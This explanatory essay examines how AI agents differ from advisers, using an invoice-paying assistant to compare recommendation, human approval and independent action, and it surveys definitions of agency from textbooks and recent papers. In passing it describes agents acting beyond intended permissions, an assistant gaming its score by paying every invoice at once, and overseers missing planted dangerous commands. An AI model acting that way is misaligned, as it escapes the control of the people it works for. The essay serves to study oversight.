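# AI agents and AI advisers: definitions of agency, human confirmation, and what the difference means for risk

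## The difference between advising, asking first and acting alone

Some AI systems only give advice, such as a recommendation, a ranking or a draft, which a person then uses or ignores. Others prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it, and some act on their own, so that people see only the result. Researchers and companies generally call a system an agent when it takes in information about its surroundings, selects actions and affects those surroundings, though stricter definitions require more. An assistant that only recommends actions cannot carry them out. Many company policies and rules treat this as a difference in risk, allowing advice fairly readily but requiring more safeguards once a system can act.

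### A firm that pays its suppliers

For example, a firm of twenty people might receive about two hundred supplier invoices a month by email. Its accounting software records what the firm ordered, and a bookkeeper pays the invoices through an online bank account. If the firm buys an AI assistant for this work, it can set the assistant up in three ways.

In arrangement A, the assistant reads the invoices and recommends which ones to pay this week, with a reason for each. It has no access to the bank. The bookkeeper reads the list, logs in to the bank and makes whatever payments seem right.

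In arrangement B, the assistant also fills in the payee, account number, amount and date for each payment. The software sends the money only if the bookkeeper clicks to approve it. That click is a confirmation step, the point at which a person must approve a proposed action before it takes effect.

In arrangement C, the assistant makes payments without anyone checking them first, although the owner may have set limits in advance and the bookkeeper can read the bank statement afterwards.

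*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, describes nearly the same three patterns. A "read-first" agent searches, compares and drafts but cannot write to the firm's systems. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares records or bookings for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrowly defined cases alone and passes every deviation to a person.

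Vendors already sell versions of B and C. The finance platform Aion launched a bill-paying agent in November 2026 that stops before every payment. Someone with approval rights then has to sign in, and typing "yes" into the chat does not count as approval, according to AI AdValorem's guide for small businesses, *The AI Finance Desk* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet works similarly for consumers, who must authorise each purchase and complete a security check (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). Payouts.com sells something closer to C. Its agents process invoices and execute payouts, and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, 2026). Small businesses seem to lean towards A. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), they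 showed more interest in AI that keeps track of bills than in AI that pays them.

Advising, asking first and acting alone all involve the same sequence of steps. It starts with information, such as an invoice for $4,800, the matching order and the bank balance. The options might then be to pay now, pay on the due date, query the amount or hold the invoice. One option is chosen, someone approves it, and someone or something carries it out. The result (a lower balance, a receipt, perhaps a complaint from the supplier) becomes information for the next round. Business software is divided into similar steps. The system in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate components for invoice capture, validation, payment proposal, payment execution and reconciliation with suppliers' statements.

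| Link in the chain | A: recommends | B: prepares and waits | C: pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information comes in | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Options take shape | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Selection of one option | Assistant proposes, bookkeeper selects | Assistant | Assistant |
| Approval | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper, by a click | Nobody for the single payment; at most the owner's limits, set in advance |
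| Action | Bookkeeper | Assistant | Assistant |
| Result feeds back | Bookkeeper, and the assistant when it next reads the accounts | Assistant and bookkeeper | Assistant |

The first two rows are the same in every column. Even in column A, the assistant reads the invoices and lists the possibilities, so the bookkeeper may never open an invoice that the list leaves out.

A and B also differ more than the word "approval" suggests. In A, the bookkeeper has to make the payment by hand and may notice, while copying the account number, that it differs from last month's. B removes this manual step, which can work as a safety check even though nobody designed it as one.

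A person can also give approval earlier in the process. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports on a trial by BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which a person approves an invoice and an AI agent then initiates and completes the payment through the supplier's website. Whether this is closer to B or C depends on how much can still go wrong between the approval and the completed payment.

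### Language models, tool calls and permissions

The firm could move from A to C without changing the AI model, because the model and the software around it do different things.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next. It writes by adding one fragment, then repeating the prediction with the longer text. Further training makes what it writes useful as answers. The plain-language guide *Tool Use / Function Calling* explains that, on its own, such a model can only read and produce text. It can write "pay this invoice", but that doesn't make the payment.

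A tool call lets that text trigger operations in other software. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, describes the procedure. The developer writes a list of available tools, with a description of each tool's inputs, and the software sends this list to the model along with the task. The model can then reply with a structured request that names a tool and gives the input values. Because the model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own," software reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back as text. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

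For the $4,800 invoice, the model might first request the purchase order and then the supplier's record. Up to this point, the model, the invoice and every word could be identical in all three arrangements. The arrangements differ at the next step, sending the money. In A, the list contains no payment tool, so the model can only recommend. In B, the model can request the payment, but the software holds the request until the bookkeeper clicks to approve it. In C, the software runs the request at once.

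*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, names two parts of the software around the model. The harness runs the loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and may include approval checkpoints. The scaffold is the additional software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or other services. Reid and colleagues count a system as an AI agent only if it has the loop. The simplest kind of chatbot doesn't have it, because the software shows the model's answer to a person and waits for the next message. Many chat products no longer fit that description. A chat service that searches the web before it answers runs a small loop, even if the user sees only a reply.

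The remaining piece is permission, meaning what the surrounding software allows a tool call to do. It covers which tools and accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend, and whether a person must agree first. Permissions can be broader than anyone intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, separates what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. For example, a bank login that lets the assistant pay the firm's regular suppliers may also let it pay a supplier that appeared yesterday, even though the owner never wanted that.

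The same actions can also be subject to different permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three arrangements in which participants supervised the same simulated day of agent activity. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, let 8 through and referred 10 to the person, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. A third group wrote four standing rules beforehand, which determined whether each action ran, was blocked or needed approval. The firm can likewise have a person review every payment, let software decide which payments a person sees, or write rules in advance that may not cover next month's invoices.

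### Agency, autonomy and influence

The question "is it an agent?", which people often ask to find out how dangerous a system is, combines three questions with different answers.

Agency, in the broad sense used here, concerns whether a system selects actions and affects its surroundings. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or directing each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, illustrates the difference with two examples. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. A system with many powerful tools that asks its user before acting has more agency and less autonomy. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can change while keeping the model, tools and environment the same. In the supplier-payment assistant,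 for example, B and C differ by one checkpoint.

Definitions of "agent" do not always follow this separation. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires an "autonomous AI agent" to be able to act without a person's approval at each step. On a strict reading, arrangement B does not meet that requirement, while Reid and colleagues would count B as an agent with a checkpoint in its harness. People who agree on how the firm's software works could therefore still disagree about whether it is an agent.

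Influence is also a separate matter. It is how much the outcome would have changed if the system's output had been different or absent. Suppose the assistant in A recommends sixty payments and the bookkeeper makes fifty-seven of them. If the bookkeeper would have chosen the same fifty-seven without help, the list had almost no influence. To measure influence, someone would have to vary the list and see whether the payments vary with it.

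*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension choices. Participants received different AI recommendations, some more aggressive than others, and were free to choose their own portfolios. Nearly a fifth did not revise their choice, and those who did moved only part of the way towards the recommendation. Although the AI could only advise, its aggressive recommendations still raised both the expected return and the risk of participants' portfolios, with no detectable improvement in risk-adjusted performance.

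Advice does not always affect what people decide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. So a convincing adviser may have no measurable influence on a particular choice, and people's opinion of advice is not a reliable measure of its influence.

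A system can also have full autonomy and little influence. If the system in arrangement C pays only the rent and the electricity, in fixed amounts on fixed dates, it has full autonomy over those payments but hardly influences them, because the bookkeeper would have paid the same sums. By contrast, an assistant in arrangement A may determine which suppliers wait another month by choosing which of two hundred invoices to put at the top of the list.

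### The assumption that advice is the safe case

A common view is that the risk is under control as long as a person makes the final decision. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and businesses, says that AI is "most defensible" when it assists human decisions and does not replace them. *Unmitigated?* (2026) collected this statement for its review of how large companies respond to AI risks. Koch and Wellbrock put assistants that answer, summarise or draft near the bottom of their autonomy ladder and call them a good entry point with "low integration risk". They list autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable places to start. However, integration risk concerns the connection to a firm's systems, so their rating does not cover whether the advice is any good.

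Solid reasons support the common view. Without a payment tool, the assistant can't empty the account with a single faulty output. The bookkeeper may know things that aren't in any file, such as that a supplier has just been sold. Paying by hand is slow, so a mistake in the assistant's reasoning affects fewer invoices before someone notices. And if a payment is wrong, a person can explain why it went out.

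Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. People who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention, and long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires. In Anthropic's own test of its coding agent, testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs only a simple approval to do so carry similar risks, even though a safety framework might rate the second as safer.

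These arguments apply most directly to B, where the person only has to click. They also apply to A, but for different reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, names over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which AI suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action that follows.

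None of this shows that advice is as risky as independent action. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues call for better support for overseers, such as deliberate pauses and training to recognise fatigue, rather than their removal. People in the pension study resisted much of the advice, and the donation study found no effect on the decision.

How much protection human involvement gives depends largely on where the person's information comes from. Suppose a fraudster sends a firm a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a new account number, and the firm's AI assistant takes it for genuine. An assistant that acts alone sends the money at once. One that asks first shows the bookkeeper a completed payment form with the supplier's name on it and a button to approve it. One that only advises writes "pay today to keep the 2% discount", and the bookkeeper opens the bank's website. If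 the bookkeeper relies on the assistant's summary in the last two cases, the fraudster can still be paid a few minutes later. If the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a number from an old contract, the payment can be stopped in both.

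## Defining an agent by perceiving, reasoning and acting

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This is the usual textbook definition, and it doesn't mention permission or approval. A person has eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, and a robot might have cameras and motors. A program takes in keystrokes, files and network messages, and it acts by writing files, sending messages or displaying something on a screen.

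Another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, adds reasoning to perception and acting. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of the third edition (2023), they describe an agent as a coupling of the three. They count a thermostat as an agent, so the reasoning can be very simple.

### From a history of percepts to an action

Russell and Norvig call what an agent takes in at one moment a percept. Suppose someone listed every possible history of percepts and wrote next to each one the action that the agent would take. That list would describe the agent's behaviour completely. It is a mathematical function, which Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, write as:

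`f: P* → A`

`P` is the set of percepts that the system could receive at one moment. The star means all finite sequences, so `P*` is the set of all possible percept histories. `A` is the set of actions open to the system (not arrangement A in the invoice example). The arrow means that `f`, the agent function, assigns an action to each history. If the agent chooses partly at random, an observer has to try each history many times to find out how likely each action is.

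Take a thermostat that switches the heater on below 19°C, switches it off above 21°C and otherwise leaves it alone. It has three percepts, which we can call cold, mild and warm, and two actions. Part of its table looks like this:

| Readings so far | Action |
|---|---|
| cold | heater on |
| cold, mild | heater on |
| warm | heater off |
| warm, mild | heater off |
| cold, mild, warm | heater off |

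The heater stays on when a mild reading follows a cold one and off when it follows a warm one, so the latest reading alone doesn't determine the action. A full table would need 88,572 rows to cover every history of up to ten readings, yet a few lines of code can produce the right action for all of them. Russell and Norvig therefore separate the agent function, which is the table, from the agent program, which is whatever produces the actions inside a physical machine. Their definition allows any kind of program, including a language model or a hand-written rule.

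The payment assistant has a table too, with richer entries. Its percepts include invoices, the results of look-ups and messages from the bookkeeper. For the version that pays without asking, part of the table might be:

| Percepts so far | Action |
|---|---|
| invoice for $4,800 | look up the purchase order |
| invoice; order matches | look up the supplier's record |
| invoice; order matches; account number unchanged | pay |
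| invoice; order matches; account number new | ask the bookkeeper to call the supplier |

If the assistant can only recommend payments, its set of actions doesn't include "pay", and the entry becomes "display a recommendation to pay". If it needs approval before paying, the entry becomes "submit the payment for approval", and the bookkeeper's click is the next percept. All three versions are agents under this definition.

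Russell and Norvig separately define a rational agent as one that selects the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. Which action is rational therefore depends on the measure. In their example, a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up could do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Similarly, a payment assistant scored on early-payment discounts might pay every invoice at once and leave nothing for wages.

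The chapter also defines "autonomy" in its own way, as the degree to which an agent relies on its own percepts and learning rather than on its designer's prior knowledge. By that definition, software that pays every invoice by a fixed rule has very little autonomy, although it is highly autonomous in the sense that it acts without anyone's approval.

### Thermostats, wind and payroll programs

*Agents*, a section of the first edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, defined an agent as something that acts in an environment. This definition was broad enough to include the wind, gravity and a lamp, as well as a dog and a computer program that buys and sells. Poole and Mackworth then distinguished purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, and grouped everything else as "nature". They added that whether something is purposive is a modelling assumption. It may make sense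 to treat a dog as purposive for one application and as part of nature for another. The third edition keeps this category of nature but drops the wind from its examples.

Russell and Norvig accept that their definition is broad. They write that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the concept as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting them into agents and non-agents. That is a fair defence for a textbook, but it doesn't help someone decide which software needs extra safeguards, because a rule that covered every agent in this sense could cover every program a firm owns.

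Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to narrow the term "agent". They compared about ten definitions then in use and pointed out that Russell and Norvig's makes every program an agent if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output. Under their own narrower definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. A designer can build in the agenda.

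A payroll program fails this test because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next. It also runs once and then stops until someone runs it again. Franklin and Graesser exclude an ordinary spell checker for the same reasons, though they think one that corrects words as a person types might well be an agent. The thermostat still passes, because the heater warms the room and the warmer room produces the next reading. They accept that thermostats and bacteria count as agents in order to have a definition. Their conditions exclude one-off processing, however sophisticated, but admit very simple machinery if it runs in a loop with its surroundings.

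### The loop inside a language-model agent

Developers who build agents on language models have arrived at a similar idea. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) Stripped down, the loop looks like this:

```
history = instructions + list of tools + task
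repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool request:
        show output to the user
        stop
    result = run(the requested tool)
    history = history + output + result
stop and report that the limit was reached
```

For the $4,800 invoice, the software fetches the purchase order and the supplier's record in the first two passes and adds each to the history. Suppose the record shows a different account number. On the third pass, the model outputs a message advising the bookkeeper to call the supplier before paying, although nobody wrote a step for changed account numbers. The output contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

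Valente (2026) explains in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* that the software resends the whole history each time because the model retains nothing between requests. Valente built a small programming agent called Ark to show how little code this takes. Its loop is 18 lines long, shorter than the 33 lines of instructions it sends to the model, and the complete agent solved eight of ten software maintenance tasks. The model in Ark can list, read and search files and run tests, but it has no tool for editing files. It ends its work by choosing an action called "finish" and returning a proposed set of changes, which other parts of the program check and apply.

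According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the message that ends the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may report that the work is complete or ask the user a question. Either way, the model's output determines whether the loop continues. GitHub's documentation for its own programming agent calls the surrounding software "purely mechanical", but such software can also intervene. For example, Anthropic lets developers intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. In the pseudo-code, a confirmation step would go just before the line that runs the tool.

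The loop is limited to 20 passes because, without an effective limit, it can keep triggering model calls and tool calls indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines this fault, which might cause an assistant to send a supplier the same query all night.

In Russell and Norvig's terms, the loop and the model together are an agent program. The history holds the percepts so far and the agent's own earlier actions, and the model's output selects the next action. The match isn't perfect, because the history can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Bolin describes how Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. An assistant halfway through two hundred invoices may be working from a condensed record, which could be missing a detail such as a changed account number.

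### Fixed workflows

A program can combine a language model with tools without letting the model choose the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "workflow" for systems in which the programmer lays down the path in advance, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. An invoice workflow might run as follows:

1. The model extracts the supplier, amount and account number from the invoice.
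2. Ordinary code compares the amount with the purchase order.
3. If the two match and the amount is below $5,000, the code makes the payment.
4. Otherwise the code places the invoice in the bookkeeper's queue.

In the invoice workflow, the programmer chose every branch and the model only reads the invoice. A tester can try each branch before the firm uses the system. But if the programmer didn't consider changed account numbers, the workflow will pay the fraudster every time someone substitutes a false one. An agent might notice the change, or it might do something no tester anticipated. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to keep agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

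Many systems combine rules set by people with decisions made by the model. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes specifications that people write for an agent's loop. These specifications set what starts the agent, its goal, how to verify the result and when to stop, while the model works out the steps in between.

Whether a system is a workflow or an agent does not determine whether it advises or acts alone. The workflow above sends money without anyone's approval. An agent with read-only tools can choose every step of an investigation into a suspicious invoice and then produce only a paragraph of advice. Willison's definition includes that agent. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which Willison criticised as vague, and whether this definition includes the invoice agent depends on whether advice counts as work.

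### Whether showing advice counts as acting

The textbooks mostly treat advice as a form of action. Russell and Norvig list displaying something on a screen as one way software acts. Poole and Mackworth's examples of agents include a diagnostic advising system that perceives and acts through people, and they call an agent semi-autonomous when a person may supply the information and carry out the task. Slides titled *Agents* from a Simon Fraser University course list Google Maps as an agent alongside robots and thermostats, although a person drives the car. Some engineers also build systems this way. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes robots for which talking to the user is a tool, like moving around and handling objects, and the loop runs all three in the same way.

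On this broad reading, the assistant's environment includes its user, so the bookkeeper is part of it just as the bank is. A sentence on the screen is an action, and its effect is whatever the bookkeeper does after reading it. We can then ask the same questions about the sentence as about a payment, including what it tends to cause and whether the system selects it for that reason. But nearly every output that somebody reads also becomes an action, even the calculator's "4", and an assistant that could empty the account falls into the same category as one that couldn't.

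A narrower reading counts something as an action only if it changes the world without a human intermediary. Franklin and Graesser lean toward this reading when they write, before giving their definition, that an agent needs no other entity "to interpret and use its output". The recommending assistant needs the bookkeeper to do that. Its list can affect what it later reads in the accounts, so it arguably meets their feedback condition, but only because the bookkeeper makes the payments.

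*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: how directly its actions affect the world, without a person in between; how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how; how far it behaves as if designed for a particular objective; and how far it plans ahead. An AI adviser scores low on directness but can score high on the other three. The paper describes a system that takes a topic and compiles a literature review by itself as more agentic than a search engine, even though both give a person something to read.

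The narrow reading gives the firm a clear line for payments, since an assistant without a payment tool can't make them, but the line is less clear for other actions. If the assistant emails a supplier to ask for a corrected invoice, the email does nothing until a person reads it, but most people would say that the assistant had acted. The narrow reading therefore needs a definition of which people count as intermediaries. The natural one is people whose job is to decide whether a proposal goes ahead, such as the bookkeeper.

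Another problem with the narrow reading is that it leads to the same conclusion whether the bookkeeper checks every account number or copies the list into the bank's website without looking. If the bookkeeper doesn't check, the list determines the payments almost as directly as a tool call would. Chan and colleagues themselves mention research suggesting that even simple prediction algorithms may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how developers train the algorithms.

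Both readings are consistent with the same facts about the software. The narrow reading describes what the system can do by itself, which someone setting permissions needs to know. The broad reading is a better starting point for estimating harm because it includes the bookkeeper's behaviour. Anyone who uses the narrow reading to exempt advice from safeguards is relying on the person between the system and the action to do some checking.

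### Recent proposals to redefine the word

Researchers have worried for decades that the term "agent" is vague. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned in 1994 that it could become a "noise" term, in a passage that Willison has reposted. Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the confusion now does damage. At one AI conference, one paper used the word for a group of language models that make medical decisions together, and another for systems that learn to play hide and seek. Tests of "agents" measure different things, and policymakers have begun to cite definitions that the research community never agreed on.

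Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must alter its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and maintain some representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Bent rates a system that meets all three as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy. Simple chatbots fail the minimum requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner passes, with intermediate autonomy. So does a personal assistant that needs its user to confirm significant decisions, so a confirmation step doesn't disqualify a system.

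Bent treats recommendation systems as a boundary case. They may qualify as agents if they keep a lasting record of the user, clearly pursue a goal in choosing what to recommend, and have a meaningful impact through the way users interact with them. In Bent's view, many fall short because they match statistical patterns "without true goal-directed behavior". This distinction is hard to apply because Bent offers no test for telling pattern matching from goal-directed behavior and acknowledges that the field still lacks measurable standards. An invoice adviser with no access to the bank would fail if it started afresh every Monday, but it might pass if it remembered which suggestions the bookkeeper had followed and planned its later advice to get more discounts taken.

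Some researchers prefer a loose definition because it leaves room for new ideas, but Bent argues that the current looseness already hinders research. Others may doubt that five dimensions can capture such varied systems, and Bent replies that people can add more later. They may also doubt that anyone could impose a vocabulary on such a scattered field, but Bent says researchers can adopt the framework as far as they find it useful.

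Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, characterises agentic systems by four properties: they persist over time, decide when to act rather than only responding to requests, pursue goals, and work in open environments that nobody has fully described in advance. Foster grants that each property is familiar from older software. The more important difference is when the system's policy, or course of action, is determined. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, compares the actual state with the desired one and applies corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent based on a language model instead generates its policy while it runs.

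Foster's notation builds on the same idea as the agent function. A policy `π: H → A` gives an action for each history of observations and actions. An agent consists of a goal `G`, a memory `M`, an interface to its environment `E`, and a generator `Π` that produces and revises policies. A language model with no memory isn't an agent under this definition, and neither is a robot that follows a preset path.

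Foster accepts that a trained model is itself a fixed function, from which one could argue that the complete system has had a single fixed policy all along. Foster bases the distinction instead on whether designers have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a complete model of the task. Foster places systems on a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generators, so the boundary is fuzzy, but it matters in practice because testers can examine a policy before deployment only if it already exists. Foster therefore recommends enforcing important limits outside the generator, in a small trusted mechanism such as a budget control.

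Foster deliberately leaves authority out of the definition, because what an agent may do is a matter between it and the person it works for. Applied to the invoice example, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Thermostat | Fixed workflow that pays | Adviser that investigates and remembers, without bank access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Only if it keeps running and its payments affect what it reads next | Doubtful, because a person must use its output |
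| Bent | Probably not, because it only reacts | Probably not, because it doesn't plan | Possibly, depending on its goals and its effect on the user |
| Foster | No, because its policy is fixed | No, because its policy is fixed | Yes, if it also starts work without waiting for a request |

The adviser comes closer than the workflow to being an agent under both recent definitions, even though only the workflow can send money, and it can send it to a fraudster with nobody watching. Bent recommends more precise agent terminology to regulators and standards bodies. If they used either definition to decide which systems need safeguards, they would also need to measure separately what each system has permission to do.

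## Weak and strong notions of agency

*Intelligent Agents*, a 1995 survey by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, sorts the competing uses of "agent" into a weak notion and a strong one. The weak notion defines an agent by properties an observer can check from outside, such as whether it works without supervision. The strong notion adds beliefs, intentions and other states that people normally attribute to one another. A strong agent in this sense isn't necessarily more capable or dangerous than a weak one.

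### Four observable properties

Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its surroundings and responds in good time when they change.
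- Initiative, which Wooldridge and Jennings call "pro-activeness": it pursues goals without waiting for an event to respond to.

Wooldridge's later lecture slides compare such an agent to a human secretary, who can take limited initiative. They add that software lacking any one of the four properties is a kind people already have.

An adviser can qualify as an agent, since a system's surroundings may consist of a user at a screen. Two of the three imagined scenes that open the survey feature a digital assistant that mainly informs its owner. In one, the assistant learns that a conference has accepted its owner's paper, looks into travel without prompting and presents the cheapest options.

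Of the four properties, only autonomy separates the three invoice assistant arrangements. In A, the assistant can read and compare invoices by itself but has no control over payments. In B, the bookkeeper intervenes in every payment. In C, the assistant has autonomy over the whole payment. Wooldridge and Jennings don't say how much intervention rules out autonomy, so A and B meet the condition only if we take the task to be advising or preparing rather than paying.

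Initiative can vary within each arrangement. An assistant in A that emails a warning as soon as a supplier's account number changes shows more initiative than one in C that only pays a fixed list of bills every Friday.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A strong agent has the same four properties, and its designers also describe or build it using concepts usually applied to humans. Wooldridge and Jennings list knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and mention that some researchers had even considered emotional agents. They divide most of these concepts into two groups. Information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, concern what the system takes to be true. Pro-attitudes, such as desire, intention and commitment, guide what it does. They suggest that any description of an agent needs at least one attitude from each group.

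Belief-desire-intention models are a common way to combine them. Suppose the invoice assistant stores the belief that the bank account holds $12,000, and its desires are to collect every early-payment discount and to keep $10,000 in reserve. When the $4,800 invoice arrives, the program can't satisfy both desires, so it selects one course of action, such as paying on the due date, as its intention. It then works towards that intention unless something important changes, instead of weighing every desire again at each step.

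AGENT0, an early programming language by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, let programmers build programs directly from such concepts. According to Wooldridge's slides, an AGENT0 program contains a list of things the agent can do, its initial beliefs and commitments, and rules for taking on new commitments. For example, when the bookkeeper requests a payment on Friday, a rule might add it to the invoice assistant's list of commitments if the assistant's stored beliefs include that the bookkeeper has authority, that the assistant can make the payment, and that it has no other commitment that day.

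This program would be a strong agent, but a very limited one. AGENT0 was only a prototype, and its agents couldn't plan. The program also couldn't pay anybody if the programmer left payments off the list of things it can do. But a payment script that nobody would describe in mental terms could empty the account. Since the strong notion concerns how people build or describe a system, it applies equally to A, B and C if they use the same model.

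An assistant based on a language model has no list of beliefs written by a programmer. If it is a strong agent, that is because people find it appropriate to describe it in mental terms, so we need to know when that description is justified.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He called such systems intentional systems. People can predict what a thermostat will do from its wiring, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what its designer made it to do, which he calls the design stance. They can also take the intentional stance and treat the thermostat as something that wants the room at 20°C and believes that the room is too cold.

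The intentional stance seems to work on almost anything. Shoham pointed out that one could coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. But he argued that this description gains us nothing, because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply in mechanical terms. Wooldridge and Jennings build this point into their definition of an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

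This makes agency depend partly on what the observer knows. A bookkeeper may find it useful to say that the assistant "thinks this invoice is a duplicate", while the programmer who wrote the rule for comparing invoice numbers doesn't need to. Wooldridge and Jennings accept that people need such language less as they learn more about a system, but they note that a complete technical description can be too complicated to use. Nobody explains why a menu appears after a mouse click by going through the computer's circuits. A complete technical description of a large language model is also too complicated to use, even for the people who trained it.

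Describing a system in mental terms is useful only if it leads to correct predictions, and users often predict incorrectly. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study that found large mismatches between what agents did and what users expected. Some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how much the agent would do in response.

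### Philosophical accounts of agency

Some philosophical definitions of agency require more than useful predictions, and others require less. According to the standard theory, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and mental states such as beliefs and desires explain intentional actions. For example, the bookkeeper pays a supplier because she wants to avoid a late fee and believes that the invoice is due. It is doubtful that the assistant acts on anything like beliefs and desires in any of the three arrangements.

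*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) objects mainly that the standard theory depends on mental states even though AI systems already show observable, agent-like behaviour. A defender of the theory can reply that behaviour is poor evidence of agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) warns that two systems can behave alike while working very differently inside, so people may hold a system responsible when it only mimics an agent. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions a middle position, held by authors who understand intentional action as acting for reasons, without tying it to beliefs and desires, and who are willing to attribute it to AI.

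Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a minimal form of agency in 2009 that doesn't require a mind. The system must be distinct from its surroundings, able to start interactions with them, and guided by goals or norms. The second condition excludes a rock rolling downhill, because the rock doesn't start rolling by itself. Goals or norms alone might not exclude it, since anything can seem to follow a norm and one could say that the rock's goal is to roll downhill. An invoice assistant is harder to classify if it chooses its own steps but runs only when the bookkeeper presses a button.

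Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave a different list in 2004: interactivity (the system and its surroundings affect each other), autonomy (it can operate without direct outside control) and adaptability (it learns from past interactions). Wissuchek and Zschech point out that leaving out goals is odd for artificial systems, since people usually build them for a purpose. One could reply that an observer can check these three features without guessing at a purpose. Wissuchek and Zschech combine the two lists into four conditions, adding guidance by goals to Floridi and Sanders's three. By either standard, an assistant that pays invoices on its own but repeats the same mistake after every correction falls short on adaptability, although it may need the most supervision.

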